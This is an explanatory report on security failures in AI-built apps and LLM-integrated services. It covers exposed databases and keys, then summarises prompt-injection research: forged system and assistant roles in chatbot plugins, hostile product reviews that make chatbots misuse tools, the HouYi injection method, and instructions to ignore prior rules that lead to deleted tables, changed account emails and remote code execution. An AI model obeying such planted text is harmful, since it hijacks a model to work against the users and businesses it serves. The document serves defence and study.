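The evidence for individual cases is stronger. Axios confirmed several, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, a list of active clinical trials at a health company, and the complete customer service conversations of a British cabinet supplier. Red Access also reported a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the applications went offline before Axios published. Axios confirmed that outsiders could read the data but reported no misuse.

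In November 2026, Claroc scanned applications built with Grok Build, an AI tool, whether or not the applications themselves contained a model. It found 43,601 addresses under the domain where Grok hosts published applications. Of the ones it tried, 37,571 were still online, and 35,578 of those (94.7%) opened without a sign-in.

Most of the open applications were games, calculators and landing pages, which their makers presumably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained sensitive or internal information, and that 650 to 800, or roughly 2%, held private data. The headline figure therefore overstates the number of private-data exposures by a factor of about fifty. The exposures were serious, though, and included a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees, a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient, and a timesheet tool that sent 18 readable passwords to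 every visitor's browser.

The makers may have believed that an obscure address would protect their applications, because each published Grok application gets its own web address, which can look like a random string. But a browser looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, and those lookups can leave records that outsiders can search. Claroc found the applications in such records without anyone sending it a link.

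A lack of technical knowledge cannot fully explain these leaks, because staff at X and at SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, made 24 of the open applications. In the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. One of the staff applications was a sales territory map covering 594 customer accounts. SpaceXSI removed the 24 after Claroc reported them, but nobody knows whether other people had already collected the data.

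### Three exposures at AI services

The leaking products in the scans above ranged from a florist's site to a hospital roster. In three other cases, the product was an AI service, and the leaked data included conversations with or between AI systems.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), its founder said he had not written a single line of its code. In early 2026, researchers at Wiz found its Supabase key in the site's code, which is normal, but the database had no row-level security, so anyone could read and change the live data. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens, each of which would let its holder act as one of the agents.

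Rankiteo also reports that the database contained 4,060 private messages, some of which included working OpenAI credentials in plain text that an intruder could have used to access accounts there. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so far fewer people were affected than the number of tokens suggests. Moltbook's team turned on row-level security within hours of hearing from the researchers, who deleted the data they had accessed. Wiz proved that outsiders could take over any account, but neither report describes anyone doing so.

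**Chat & Ask AI** is a mobile chatbot that claims more than 50 million users. It is a "wrapper", an application that passes users' messages to other companies' models, in this case those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nothing published shows whether people or AI wrote its code. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher called Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

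The database was Google's Firebase, and the fault resembled the one in Claroc's test. By default, Firebase makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this application any authenticated user could open the storage where the messages were kept. Harry copied a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users to study them. His is the only known extraction, but it is unclear from 404 Media's report whether anyone with worse intentions had already accessed the data.

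**Lovable** had a flaw in its own service, rather than in the applications its customers make. In April 2026, a researcher using the name weezerOSINT showed that someone with a free account could use a handful of requests to retrieve other users' source code, database credentials and conversations with the coding model. The interface did not check whether the person requesting a project was allowed to see it, the same kind of flaw as the bicycle shop's missing check on order numbers. The flaw reportedly affected projects created before November 2025.

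According to wiwi, the researcher had reported the problem 48 days earlier through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies, and HackerOne had marked the report as a duplicate. Lovable initially attributed part of the problem to users misunderstanding its settings, but later acknowledged that a change in February had accidentally reopened access to the chat histories of public projects. The published facts establish that data was exposed, but not that anyone misused it. The flaw could have done more damage than an open table in a single application, because credentials obtained through it could have opened many customers' databases at once.

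### Secrets inside the application

Applications can also leak data by exposing a secret key. Supabase's public key is harmless when the row-level security rules are right, but its secret "service role" key, meant for servers, bypasses those rules entirely. A builder who puts the secret key in a web page by mistake exposes every table, including those with careful rules. Abbi Labs lists this key among the secrets its scanner searches for in the code of public websites.

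Keys for language models leak because of where the application calls the model from. In the bicycle shop, the server held the model provider's key and never sent it to the browser. A builder who skips the server and has the browser or phone call the provider directly must include the key in the application. Exposed credentials were common in RedHunt Labs' scan of generated sites and Help Net Security's report on iPhone apps, described earlier.

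*That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by Oversecured, a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, examines independent AI companions and chatbots on Google's app store. One chatbot contained its developer's OpenAI token and a private key for Google Cloud. Anyone could download the app, unpack it with standard tools and copy both. A thief could use the token to run OpenAI's models at the developer's expense. The Google key was for a project named "invoice_maker", the developer's own billing system. Oversecured adds that the key could also give access to users' conversations if the developer kept them in the same project, but it did not establish that they were there.

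A developer can fix this by canceling the old key and moving the call to a server, but copies of the app already on people's phones will stop working until their owners update them, which gives a small company a reason to delay. Oversecured withheld the names of the apps because the flaws were still unpatched when it published. Anyone could have used the credentials it found, but it did not report that anyone had done so.

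Another app on its list, an AI companion, exposed conversations without any stolen key. Its chat window ran page code from other apps on the same phone. A malicious app could have read the chat history, inserted messages that appeared to come from the companion, or displayed a fake login screen.

### Why chat logs are unusually sensitive

Chat logs can be more sensitive than an order history, which reveals an address and purchases. The messages in Chat & Ask AI included questions about suicide and making methamphetamine, and requests for help writing suicide notes. Oversecured lists relationships, sexual preferences, loneliness, money trouble and family conflict among the things people tell AI companions. It notes that these apps have no equivalent of HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records, even when users tell them things a patient might tell a therapist.

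These applications make a leak worse by keeping a long record of each user's conversations in one place. A language model does not retain earlier messages by itself, so the application usually saves them and sends them again with each new request. Users also expect to find their old chats. In the Chat & Ask AI database, each user's record contained the complete chat history, the time of each chat, the name the user had given the chatbot and the model the user had chosen.

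Free text is also hard to protect selectively. A developer who knows which column holds phone numbers can put them in a separate table with stricter rules, as Abbi Labs advises, but can't do the same for a phone number, password or diagnosis that a user types in the middle of a conversation. The OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages were in a field intended for chat, where no rule about credentials would have applied.

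This also affects the scans, because UpGuard judged most databases by their column names, and a column called "message" could hold small talk or a medical history. Its count of databases with personal data may therefore miss some of the most sensitive ones. Conversations can also expose people who never used the application, such as the patients in the hospital summaries that Red Access found, who had talked to a doctor.

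## What happens when hostile text reaches the model?

In most of the leaks described so far, strangers could reach an open database or an exposed key without going through the model. They can also attack the bicycle shop's assistant through the model, because the shop copies text from customers and reviewers into the prompt. Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied the kind of chatbot that such a shop would probably install, a ready-made plugin that connects a website to a commercial model. They searched Common Crawl for sites that used any of 17 such plugins and found 10,417 in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive.

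The count includes chatbots that no longer worked, so the totals for affected sites are higher than the number of working chatbots an attacker could reach. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, only 125 (62.5%) had a chatbot that answered. The most common cause of failure was an OpenAI account with no credit left.

### Message roles

An application sends the model a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the visitor types, the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies, and the tool role holds whatever a tool returned, such as an order record or a search result.

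The model reads the labels as more text, and they protect the application only as far as training has taught the model to rank them. To train this, the provider builds conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this training from OpenAI with four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. A program kept generating new attacks on the model during training. The training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it followed the ranking.

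The ranking is hard to teach. Guo and colleagues note that a model may violate the ranking because it misunderstood an instruction, and that a model can score well by refusing too much. Their training also modestly lowered the model's win rate against an older model, o1, in head-to-head chat comparisons, from 71% to 66%, according to OpenAI.

All of this assumes that the developer labels each message correctly. Many of the plugins did not, and Kaya and colleagues found two separate faults.

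### A conversation history that the visitor can change

When the customer asks the shop's assistant a third question, the application has to send the model the earlier messages again. It can store them on the server, with the model provider, or in her browser. If they are in her browser, the browser sends the whole conversation back with each new question.

Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, relied on the browser to send back the conversation and never checked that it was genuine. A visitor could forge the assistant's earlier messages. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add a message labeled "system", which the model would treat as coming from the developer. Site owners would have had trouble noticing, because none of the eight dashboards showed the forged messages.

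The researchers tested this fault on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites (73%). The researchers could not see the real prompts, so they judged by hand whether a reply looked like one. The chatbots probably invented few of these prompts, because 76% closely matched templates that the plugin's maker had published. Since those templates were already public, most of the leaked prompts contained nothing secret. The result matters more as evidence that a visitor could override the chatbot's instructions.

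### Customer reviews mixed with the shop's own text

Fifteen plugins could read the owner's website automatically so that the chatbot could answer questions about products. They removed the page formatting but kept all the visible text, so a stranger's review looked the same as a description written by staff. Seven of the plugins then put this text in a system message, which has the highest priority, although outside material is supposed to have the lowest.

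A hostile review can do more damage than a forged conversation, which changes only the forger's own chat. The review stays in the chatbot's reference material and can affect any customer whose question retrieves it. Most of the plugins logged questions and answers but not the retrieved text, so an owner looking into a strange answer would not see the review that caused it.

To find out how many shops were exposed, the researchers randomly sampled 100 online shops with working chatbots made by the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 replied with details from the reviews. They posted no hostile reviews, so the test shows that strangers' text reached the model at 13% of the shops, but not that an attack would have worked there.

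The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers. The test also did not cover guest posts, support threads or social media feeds, which can contain text from strangers too.

### What the forged roles made possible

Kaya and colleagues built their own copy of a typical chatbot, a sales assistant for a water bottle brand, to measure the effect of these faults without attacking anyone. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts based on those they had found on live sites. The loosest prompt gave the chatbot a role but few limits. The second told it to refuse work outside that role, and the third also banned programming. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

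One attack was meant to make the sales assistant write a computer program, which would let a stranger use the model at the shop's expense. Another was meant to make the chatbot misuse a tool that sends notices to the staff's chat channels, by posting a link of the attacker's choosing in a channel that the whole company reads, as in phishing. The table shows the average success rates.

| Role of the attacker's message | Programming: loose prompt | Programming: strict prompt | Programming: ban on programming | Tool misuse: loose prompt | Tool misuse: strict prompt | Tool misuse: ban on programming |
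|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System (five OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| User | 10% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The researchers summarize the off-topic success rate as 25–100% when the roles were broken and 0–25% when they were kept. Two averages in the table fall below the first range, 24% for forged system messages and 15% for forged assistant messages, both under the ban on programming.

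Stricter system prompts greatly reduced off-topic work and stopped it entirely when the attacker could write only as a user. They gave almost no protection against misuse of the tool, probably because they told the chatbot to refuse work outside its job, and sending notices was part of its job. When the attacker could write in the system role, misuse even rose with stricter prompts. However, this is weak evidence that strict prompts increase misuse, because most of the rise came from two models that went from almost never following the attacker to always doing so.

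The models behind the 37% in the bottom row also differed widely. The three Google models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the attacker's instructions every time, and the other seven almost never did.

In a further experiment, the researchers put a hostile review on a product page telling the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results, then asked an innocent question about the product. With the loose prompt, the attack succeeded in 41% of runs when the page text was added to the system prompt, and in 13% when it arrived in the tool role. The strict prompt lowered these figures to 35% and 6%. Correctly labeling the page text as tool output therefore helped a good deal but didn't remove the risk.

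Some newer and more capable models did worse when the review was part of the system prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the review's instructions ten times out of ten and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 nine times, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. The researchers suggest that stronger models follow added system instructions more reliably. If so, training a model to follow its system prompt more closely could help an attacker who can write in that prompt. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might behave differently.

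### What the plugin makers did

In October 2024, the researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the unprotected conversation history. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, which ran on about half of the affected sites, had moved the history to its own server. It also released stricter prompt templates that ban programming, probably because customers had complained about abuse.

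The maker of the second most popular plugin called the problem "a delicate balance" and left the fault in place because some customers' setups depend on editing messages. The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. None of the other six had fixed the fault when the researchers published. The seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

The researchers warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about hostile text in reviews, but neither acted. The researchers also wrote a program that uses a model to find the parts of a page that customers wrote, so that the owner can leave them out. On ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. As a second defense, they had a model rewrite the instructions for each tool to rule out misuse, which cut the success of their attacks by 40–75%. They did not test either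 defense against an attacker who adapted to it.

The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, which gave attackers more to misuse. Within three months, 144 chatbots were using them. Of these, 42 had tools that the site's developer had built, apparently including order lookups and password recovery.

### An earlier test of commercial products

Forged roles make injection easier, but in 2023 attackers often succeeded just by typing into the application. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, on ten commercial products and had only partial success, on two of them.

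Most of the other applications resisted because of features that weren't designed as defenses. Some treated the visitor's text as material to analyze, so they analyzed a command to ignore instructions instead of following it. Others accepted only replies in a fixed format, or worked in several steps with time limits that a hijacked reply could exceed. A determined attacker could get around these features.

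The researchers then built a tool called HouYi that analyzed each product before attacking it. Its messages had three parts: a normal request for that product, a passage that made the model treat the task as finished, and the attacker's own request in the format the product expected. If the attack failed, the tool changed the wording and tried again. It succeeded against 31 of 36 products (86%), and ten vendors, including the note-taking company Notion, confirmed the findings.

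The researchers chose the products from a directory of popular AI tools, so the 86% is not a rate for all applications. The main harms were copied system prompts and free use of the vendor's model, which hurt the vendor more than its customers. The models behind the products are also long out of date. The result is useful mainly as a baseline for how little a product's own design protected it once the attacker adapted.

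### Hostile text combined with an ordinary web flaw

Customers can lose more when hostile text reaches an older kind of flaw. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how a model can carry an attacker's request to a part of the application that the attacker cannot reach directly. The application usually creates the flaw by trusting whatever the model passes on.

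One of their examples happened almost exactly as in the bicycle shop. A company's chatbot took an order number from the conversation, looked it up and returned the result without checking who was asking. An outsider asked for the contact details on other people's orders and received email and delivery addresses. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and the chatbot did not limit the number of requests, so the outsider could have worked through them one by one. The request was hardly an attack on the model. A model that resisted every prompt injection could still have answered it, because it had no information showing that the order belonged to someone else.

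In another real case, the chat page of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek inserted the model's replies into the page as live code. A researcher showed that a prompt could make the model output a script that ran in the browser and could read the user's login token, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Attackers can reach databases and code runners through the model in similar ways, and the damage there can be much greater.

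Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a deliberately flawed concert-ticket assistant and ran it with seven models to separate the model's part from the application's. The assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address it received. The same server hosted an administrators' page with no login, which the assistant could open but outsiders could not. The attacker tried to make the assistant probe the server, reveal user records or delete data. The researchers tried each of four attacks ten times, for 40 attempts per model.

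| Model | Successful attacks out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |

The two zeros are limited evidence of security because the ten attempts at each attack took place in a single conversation, and a model that has just refused a request tends to refuse it again. The researchers also did not refine their prompts against the models that resisted.

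They then gave the assistant a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. This stopped the four direct attacks on every model. A hostile concert review that falsely stated the list had changed still worked ten times out of ten on Llama 3.3. Without the list, the same model had followed a planted review six times out of ten, but the researchers had also rewritten the review, so the comparison doesn't show that the list made the attack more likely to succeed.

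The list failed because it was only in the prompt, so the application relied on the model to enforce it. If the application's code had built each address from the name of a concert, the assistant could not have requested the administrators' page, whatever the review contained. Requiring a login for that page would also have stopped the attack. Either change would have worked with all seven models.

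### How well current models resist

Providers' latest models resist injection much better than the models in these studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks by the company's automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for direct attacks was 99.99%. OpenAI also uses this automated attacker in training, so the test partly measures resistance to the kinds of attacks the model was trained on.

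An outside test by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks selected from public contests, gave a less favorable result. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection test.

Indirect attacks remain the harder problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two other models in the same family, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). According to the article, these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the odds of a breach in a real product.

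The same model can be safe in one product and weak in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

A low average success rate per attempt can hide a few weak points, and an attacker with time can look for them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some situations withstand repeated attempts while others fail quickly. Anyone who can open a chat window on a shop's site can try hundreds of times unless the shop limits the number of messages.

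### Why a good score may not protect an application

A test with a fixed list of attacks can make a defense look far stronger than it is. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions in outside text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples against a version trained with an earlier method. An attacking model trained specifically to beat that version succeeded on 94.0%, almost as often as against the model with no defense (97.9%). Their new method, which gives feedback on each small piece of the answer instead of the whole answer, lowered the 94.0% rate to 9.0% with little loss of ability on ordinary tasks.

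The new method covers only indirect injection and works only if the application marks which text is trusted. The seven chatbot plugins that put web pages in the system message would remove that mark. A shop that installed one of them could therefore lose most of the benefit of using a well-defended model.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, also used an adaptive attacker. They put three made-up secrets in a system prompt and let the attacker rewrite its messages over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. Warnings in the prompt, marks around the user's text and a filter on incoming messages all failed between rounds 39 and 277. A filter in the application's own code, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in repeated runs of 5,000 attacks each.

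That perfect score may overstate the filter's protection, because both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked only for exact matches. If the model had translated a secret or spelled it out with spaces, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems. Keeping secrets out of the prompt is safer than relying on a filter to catch them.

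### How much of the risk comes from the model

The model and the code around it both have a large effect on whether an attack works. In the concert-ticket test, the same code allowed between 0 and 40 successful attacks, depending on the model. In the chatbot experiments, an attack that usually failed often worked on the same models when the code handled roles differently.

The code matters more for the size of the damage, because it determines what a misled model can reach. The code can also fail when nobody has misled the model, as happened with the chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses.

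If a small company moves to the newer model, it can benefit from a provider's progress without doing any security work, but some owners don't switch. In the spot check of 200 sites, two chatbots had stopped working because the provider had retired their models and nobody had chosen a replacement.

Even carefully written applications will still carry some risk. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injection attacks by nine properties in *The Devil is in the Context*, such as whether a user could see the hostile text, whether it waits for a certain event, and whether it changes the assistant's stored memory. They found that most of the nine published test sets they examined concentrate on one common type of attack, a single visible instruction in plain words that takes effect at once. Of all possible pairings of two properties, 13% appeared in none of the test sets. Attacks on real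 products have been more varied. In one, a document about Albert Einstein made Microsoft's Copilot assistant store a hostile instruction in its memory after the user answered a harmless question, and the instruction affected later conversations.

One of their categories is especially hard for the bicycle shop to defend against, because the hostile text may only change what the answer says, without asking for a tool call or a secret. A review could lead the assistant to quote a false price or to say that a chain fits a bike when it doesn't. Access checks and address lists would not catch this, because the assistant only answers the customer's question. The shop can leave reviews out of the prompt, but then its assistant can't tell customers what other buyers thought of the chain.

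## What goes wrong when the model can run code or query a database?

A hostile review that makes the bicycle shop's assistant quote a false price changes only what a customer reads. The same review can do far more damage if the shop's server runs database queries or code that the assistant writes. Most flaws of this kind arise because the application passes the model's output to a powerful tool as if a trusted programmer had written it.

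The shop's order tool limits the damage, because the model supplies only an order number and the shop's own code does the rest. Many developers instead start from a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building language model applications. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two of the most popular, include parts that let the model write an entire database query, which the framework then runs. LangChain also has parts that run Python code the model writes. A startup whose product answers questions about a customer's sales data needs something like this, since its developers can't predict every question.

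### From a question to a deleted table

LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature turns a question in plain English into a database query. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a study from 2025, trace how it works:

1. A user types a question, such as a request for the total sales of each product.
2. LlamaIndex copies the question into a template with three blanks. The other two blanks hold the type of database and a description of its tables. The template tells the model to write a correct query, use only the listed tables, and set out its work under labels for the question, the query, the result and the answer. The filled template ends at the label for the query, so the model continues with one.
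3. The model writes the query. For the sales question, it is a harmless command that reads and adds up figures.
4. LlamaIndex extracts the query from the model's reply.
5. LlamaIndex sends the query to the database, which runs it. The result becomes the basis of the answer.

An attacker only has to change the text in step 1. In the researchers' example, the user tells the model to ignore its instructions and delete a table of city statistics. LlamaIndex fills in the template as before, the model writes a valid command to delete the table, and the database runs it. Nothing between steps 3 and 5 checks whether the command reads data or deletes it.

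Parameterized queries don't help here, because the model writes the whole command.

The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-23751. NVD's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), the US government's record of it, lists five affected LlamaIndex components in versions up to 0.9.34 and gives the example of a user deleting a year's student records. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 9.8. The damage in a particular product depends on its database account's permissions, which the score does not reflect. If the account can only read data, the deletion will fail.

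The attacker can be someone other than the user. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes an agent that reads product descriptions from a database to summarize them. One description contains an instruction to drop the table, and the agent does so. The user only asked for a summary and may not know why the products disappeared.

### 221 flaws in popular agent projects

To find out how common such flaws are, Shen and colleagues collected 221 reported flaws in the 50 open-source agent projects with the most stars on GitHub. They found these in the CVE catalogue, the projects' security notices and public bug reports. The projects are language model applications and frameworks for building them, and Shen and colleagues did not record whether AI wrote the code. Their count also can't be used to estimate the rate of flaws in startups' products, because popular projects attract more people looking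 for flaws.

The flaws had a mean CVSS score of 7.89, and 74.1% were rated high or critical. Code injection, which lets an attacker run code of their choice, was the most common type (48 flaws) and the most severe (a mean score of 9.24). Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, was second most common (39 flaws), followed by failures of login and access control (35 flaws).

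Most of the flaws could have occurred in any web application. The researchers classed 82 (37.1%) as specific to agents, meaning that an attack has to pass through a part that ordinary software lacks, such as the prompt, the model or the store of reference documents. Of these, 52 came from passing the model's output to a tool without filtering it. This was the most common cause overall and accounted for most of the 68 flaws found in tools.

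Some of the 82 did not involve a misled model. One LlamaIndex component that searches reference documents pasted the user's search text directly into a SQL command. This is traditional SQL injection, and an attacker could use it to take full control of the server. A LangChain component that loads websites followed every address in a site's own list of pages. The site's owner could list an address on the application's internal network, and the loader might then copy private pages into the assistant's reference material.

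### How the maintainers responded

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, the people who review and publish changes to the code. Shen and colleagues recorded what the maintainers did about each report:

| Response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took action within 60 days | 133 | 60.2% |
| Took action later | 26 | 11.8% |
| Replied but took no action | 10 | 4.5% |
| Did not reply, or disputed the report | 52 | 23.5% |

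The maintainers therefore did nothing about 62 flaws (28.1%). When they did act, they were usually quick, with a median of 11 days.

Of 159 attempted fixes, 104 (65%) closed the flaw completely. Another 12 work only if whoever installs the software configures it properly, and attackers could still exploit the remaining 43. The researchers judged the first two groups effective, which together make up 73% of the attempts.

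Maintainers most often tried to fix these flaws by adding a filter that rejects dangerous input. They did this for 93 flaws, and in 24 cases the filter had gaps that attackers could get through. In another 17 failed attempts, the maintainers only published a warning or moved the risky code to a package labeled experimental.

More than half of the 43 failures involved unfiltered model output reaching a tool. Some maintainers did not think a full fix was possible. A Langflow developer argued that even a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, would not be enough because "there are too many ways to escape it", and that administrators should not let clients run code at all. A maintainer of MetaGPT, a project in which agents write software, pointed to a "tradeoff between security and functionality." MetaGPT has to run the programs it writes to test them, and a legitimate program may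 delete files.

LlamaIndex responded more bluntly to the text-to-SQL flaw, saying "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL." It said that developers who use the feature are responsible for using it safely, and that its security policy generally excludes SQL flaws from rewards and CVE listings.

That position is reasonable for a general-purpose library, whose maintainers can't know which tables are sensitive in someone else's database. But it is risky for a startup that assumes a popular framework is safe by default, because a team of two may not know that the maintainers have left the check to them.

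### PALChain and the filter that never closed

The history of PALChain, a LangChain component, shows why filtering model output is difficult. PALChain answers reasoning and arithmetic questions by asking the model for a short Python program, running it and returning the result. At first it ran whatever the model wrote, so an attacker could ask for a program that executed commands on the server. Researchers reported this as CVE-2023-36258.

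LangChain's first fix was a filter that inspected the structure of each program and rejected a list of imports and functions. Researchers soon found a built-in Python function that did the same thing as the blocked ones but wasn't on the list, and LangChain added it. The researchers then reached the blocked functions indirectly, through features that let a Python program examine its own objects. LangChain blocked the names used for that too, but other routes remained.

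A LangChain developer eventually wrote that no filter for dangerous elements could guarantee safety. Permitting only a short list of safe operations would have been more reliable, but PALChain was meant to solve open-ended problems and would have solved far fewer of them under that restriction. LangChain moved PALChain to a separate package for experimental code, meant to let people share ideas without others mistaking them for finished products.

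Moving PALChain to the experimental package warned developers but did not fix the component. Anyone who installs that package and connects PALChain to a public chat page takes on the original risk, which is why Shen and colleagues consider this kind of move a weak remedy.

### Earlier attacks on working applications

A flaw in a framework harms users only if someone builds a product on the flawed part. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested how often building on flawed parts led to a working attack. They are not the Liu and Deng who built HouYi. Remote code execution (RCE) means an outsider can run code on the application's server.

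Their tool, LLMSmith, first traced paths through the code of 11 frameworks, from the functions developers call to those that execute code. It found 20 flaws, and six of the resulting CVE entries scored 9.8. The researchers then looked for public applications likely to use the flawed parts. They found 24 with published source code and 27 without, mostly in directories of AI tools.

The applications were hard to test because models tend to invent plausible output. An application that couldn't run code might still reply as if it had. The researchers therefore asked each application for results that a model can't work out by itself, such as the hash of a random string (a scrambled value that only a precise calculation produces). If the application got at least two of three such questions right, they tried to make it run system commands.

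Researchers broke into 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen allowed code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14, they could gain lasting control of the server, and in four of those, full administrator rights. Seven of the 16 applications that ran the researchers' code did so in response to a plain request. The others required extra wording to overcome the model's instructions or a trick to get around a code filter.

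The 33% rate does not apply to language model applications in general, because the researchers picked applications that looked vulnerable. It also understates the risk among working applications that run generated code. Of the 34 failed attempts, 13 were against applications that were malfunctioning and ten against applications that couldn't run code. Without those 23, the researchers succeeded against 17 of 28 (61%). They could identify a protection as the reason the attack failed in only two of the 51 applications.

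The researchers altered their own copy of one application to secretly record the OpenAI keys its users typed in, which showed that an attacker who controlled the server could also harm other users. When they reported the flaws, some developers added protections within two hours, but seven reports had received no reply.

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a small job-listing site for their 2025 paper, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. Its LangChain chatbot used a database account that could read and change everything. With LangChain's standard template, the chatbot ran any query a user asked for, including one that deleted the table of users. This was hardly an attack on the model, because its instructions didn't prohibit deletion.

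The researchers then added prohibitions to the prompt. A simple request to ignore them failed, but asking the chatbot to play a database assistant that could run any command worked in all 20 attempts. Another instruction limited each user to their own records. A user got around it by claiming to be someone else.

They also planted instructions in job postings. One made the chatbot tell other people that there were no jobs. A more harmful one targeted a type of chatbot that can run several queries for each question. When an innocent user asked about jobs, the chatbot changed another user's email address to the attacker's and then answered normally. The attacker could then have taken over the account by requesting a new password.

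Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications on their own machines and gave two security analysts up to three hours with each. The analysts found flaws in all five. Four allowed unauthorized changes to data. In the fifth, Dataherald, the analysts could only make the assistant give false answers, because its code blocked any query that changed data.

The five projects were among the more popular of their type, and five is too few to estimate a rate. The tests also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far easier to mislead than current models. Dataherald's result depends less on the model, since its code would block a deletion whichever model wrote it.

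### What newer records show

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, use a stricter definition than Shen and colleagues, counting a flaw only if an attack requires a model to take part. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 published flaws in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 (1.4%) that met the definition. Another 75 were in systems built around language models but could be exploited without the model's involvement.

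The gap between 1.4% and the earlier study's 37.1% doesn't mean the problem has shrunk, because Ma and colleagues included general machine-learning software, which often has no agent or tools, and left out cases with too little evidence. The LlamaIndex search flaw that Shen and colleagues classed as specific to agents would fail the stricter test, because the attacker's text reaches the database without passing through a model.

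The flaws that do need a model are unusually serious, and 21 of the 41 (51.2%) are critical. Most still come from the original fault, with 20 cases of executing code or formulas that the model wrote and seven of running its database queries. These faults have also recurred within projects. LLMSmith found that the Langroid framework executed generated code without checking it, and a 2025 CVE entry describes a similar flaw in another part of Langroid.

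In the remaining 14 cases, the fault was outside code runners and databases. In seven of these, including one in a third-party connector, the harm came from the model's choice of tool or the details it supplied. Four involved displaying the model's output unsafely on a page. The other three were in programs that interpret the model's output. One of these was in the code that reads tool calls in vLLM, software for running models on one's own servers, so an attack can succeed before any tool has run.

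Startups now often ask a coding agent to fix such problems. Ma and colleagues tested how well this works by pairing five repair agents with four models and checking each fix against several versions of the attack and under normal use. On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of the 41 flaws, about 11 percentage points lower than their rate on the 75 flaws that don't need a model. The best pair fixed 22 of the 41, and no pair fixed more than two of the seven query flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the strongest results, and newer models may do better.

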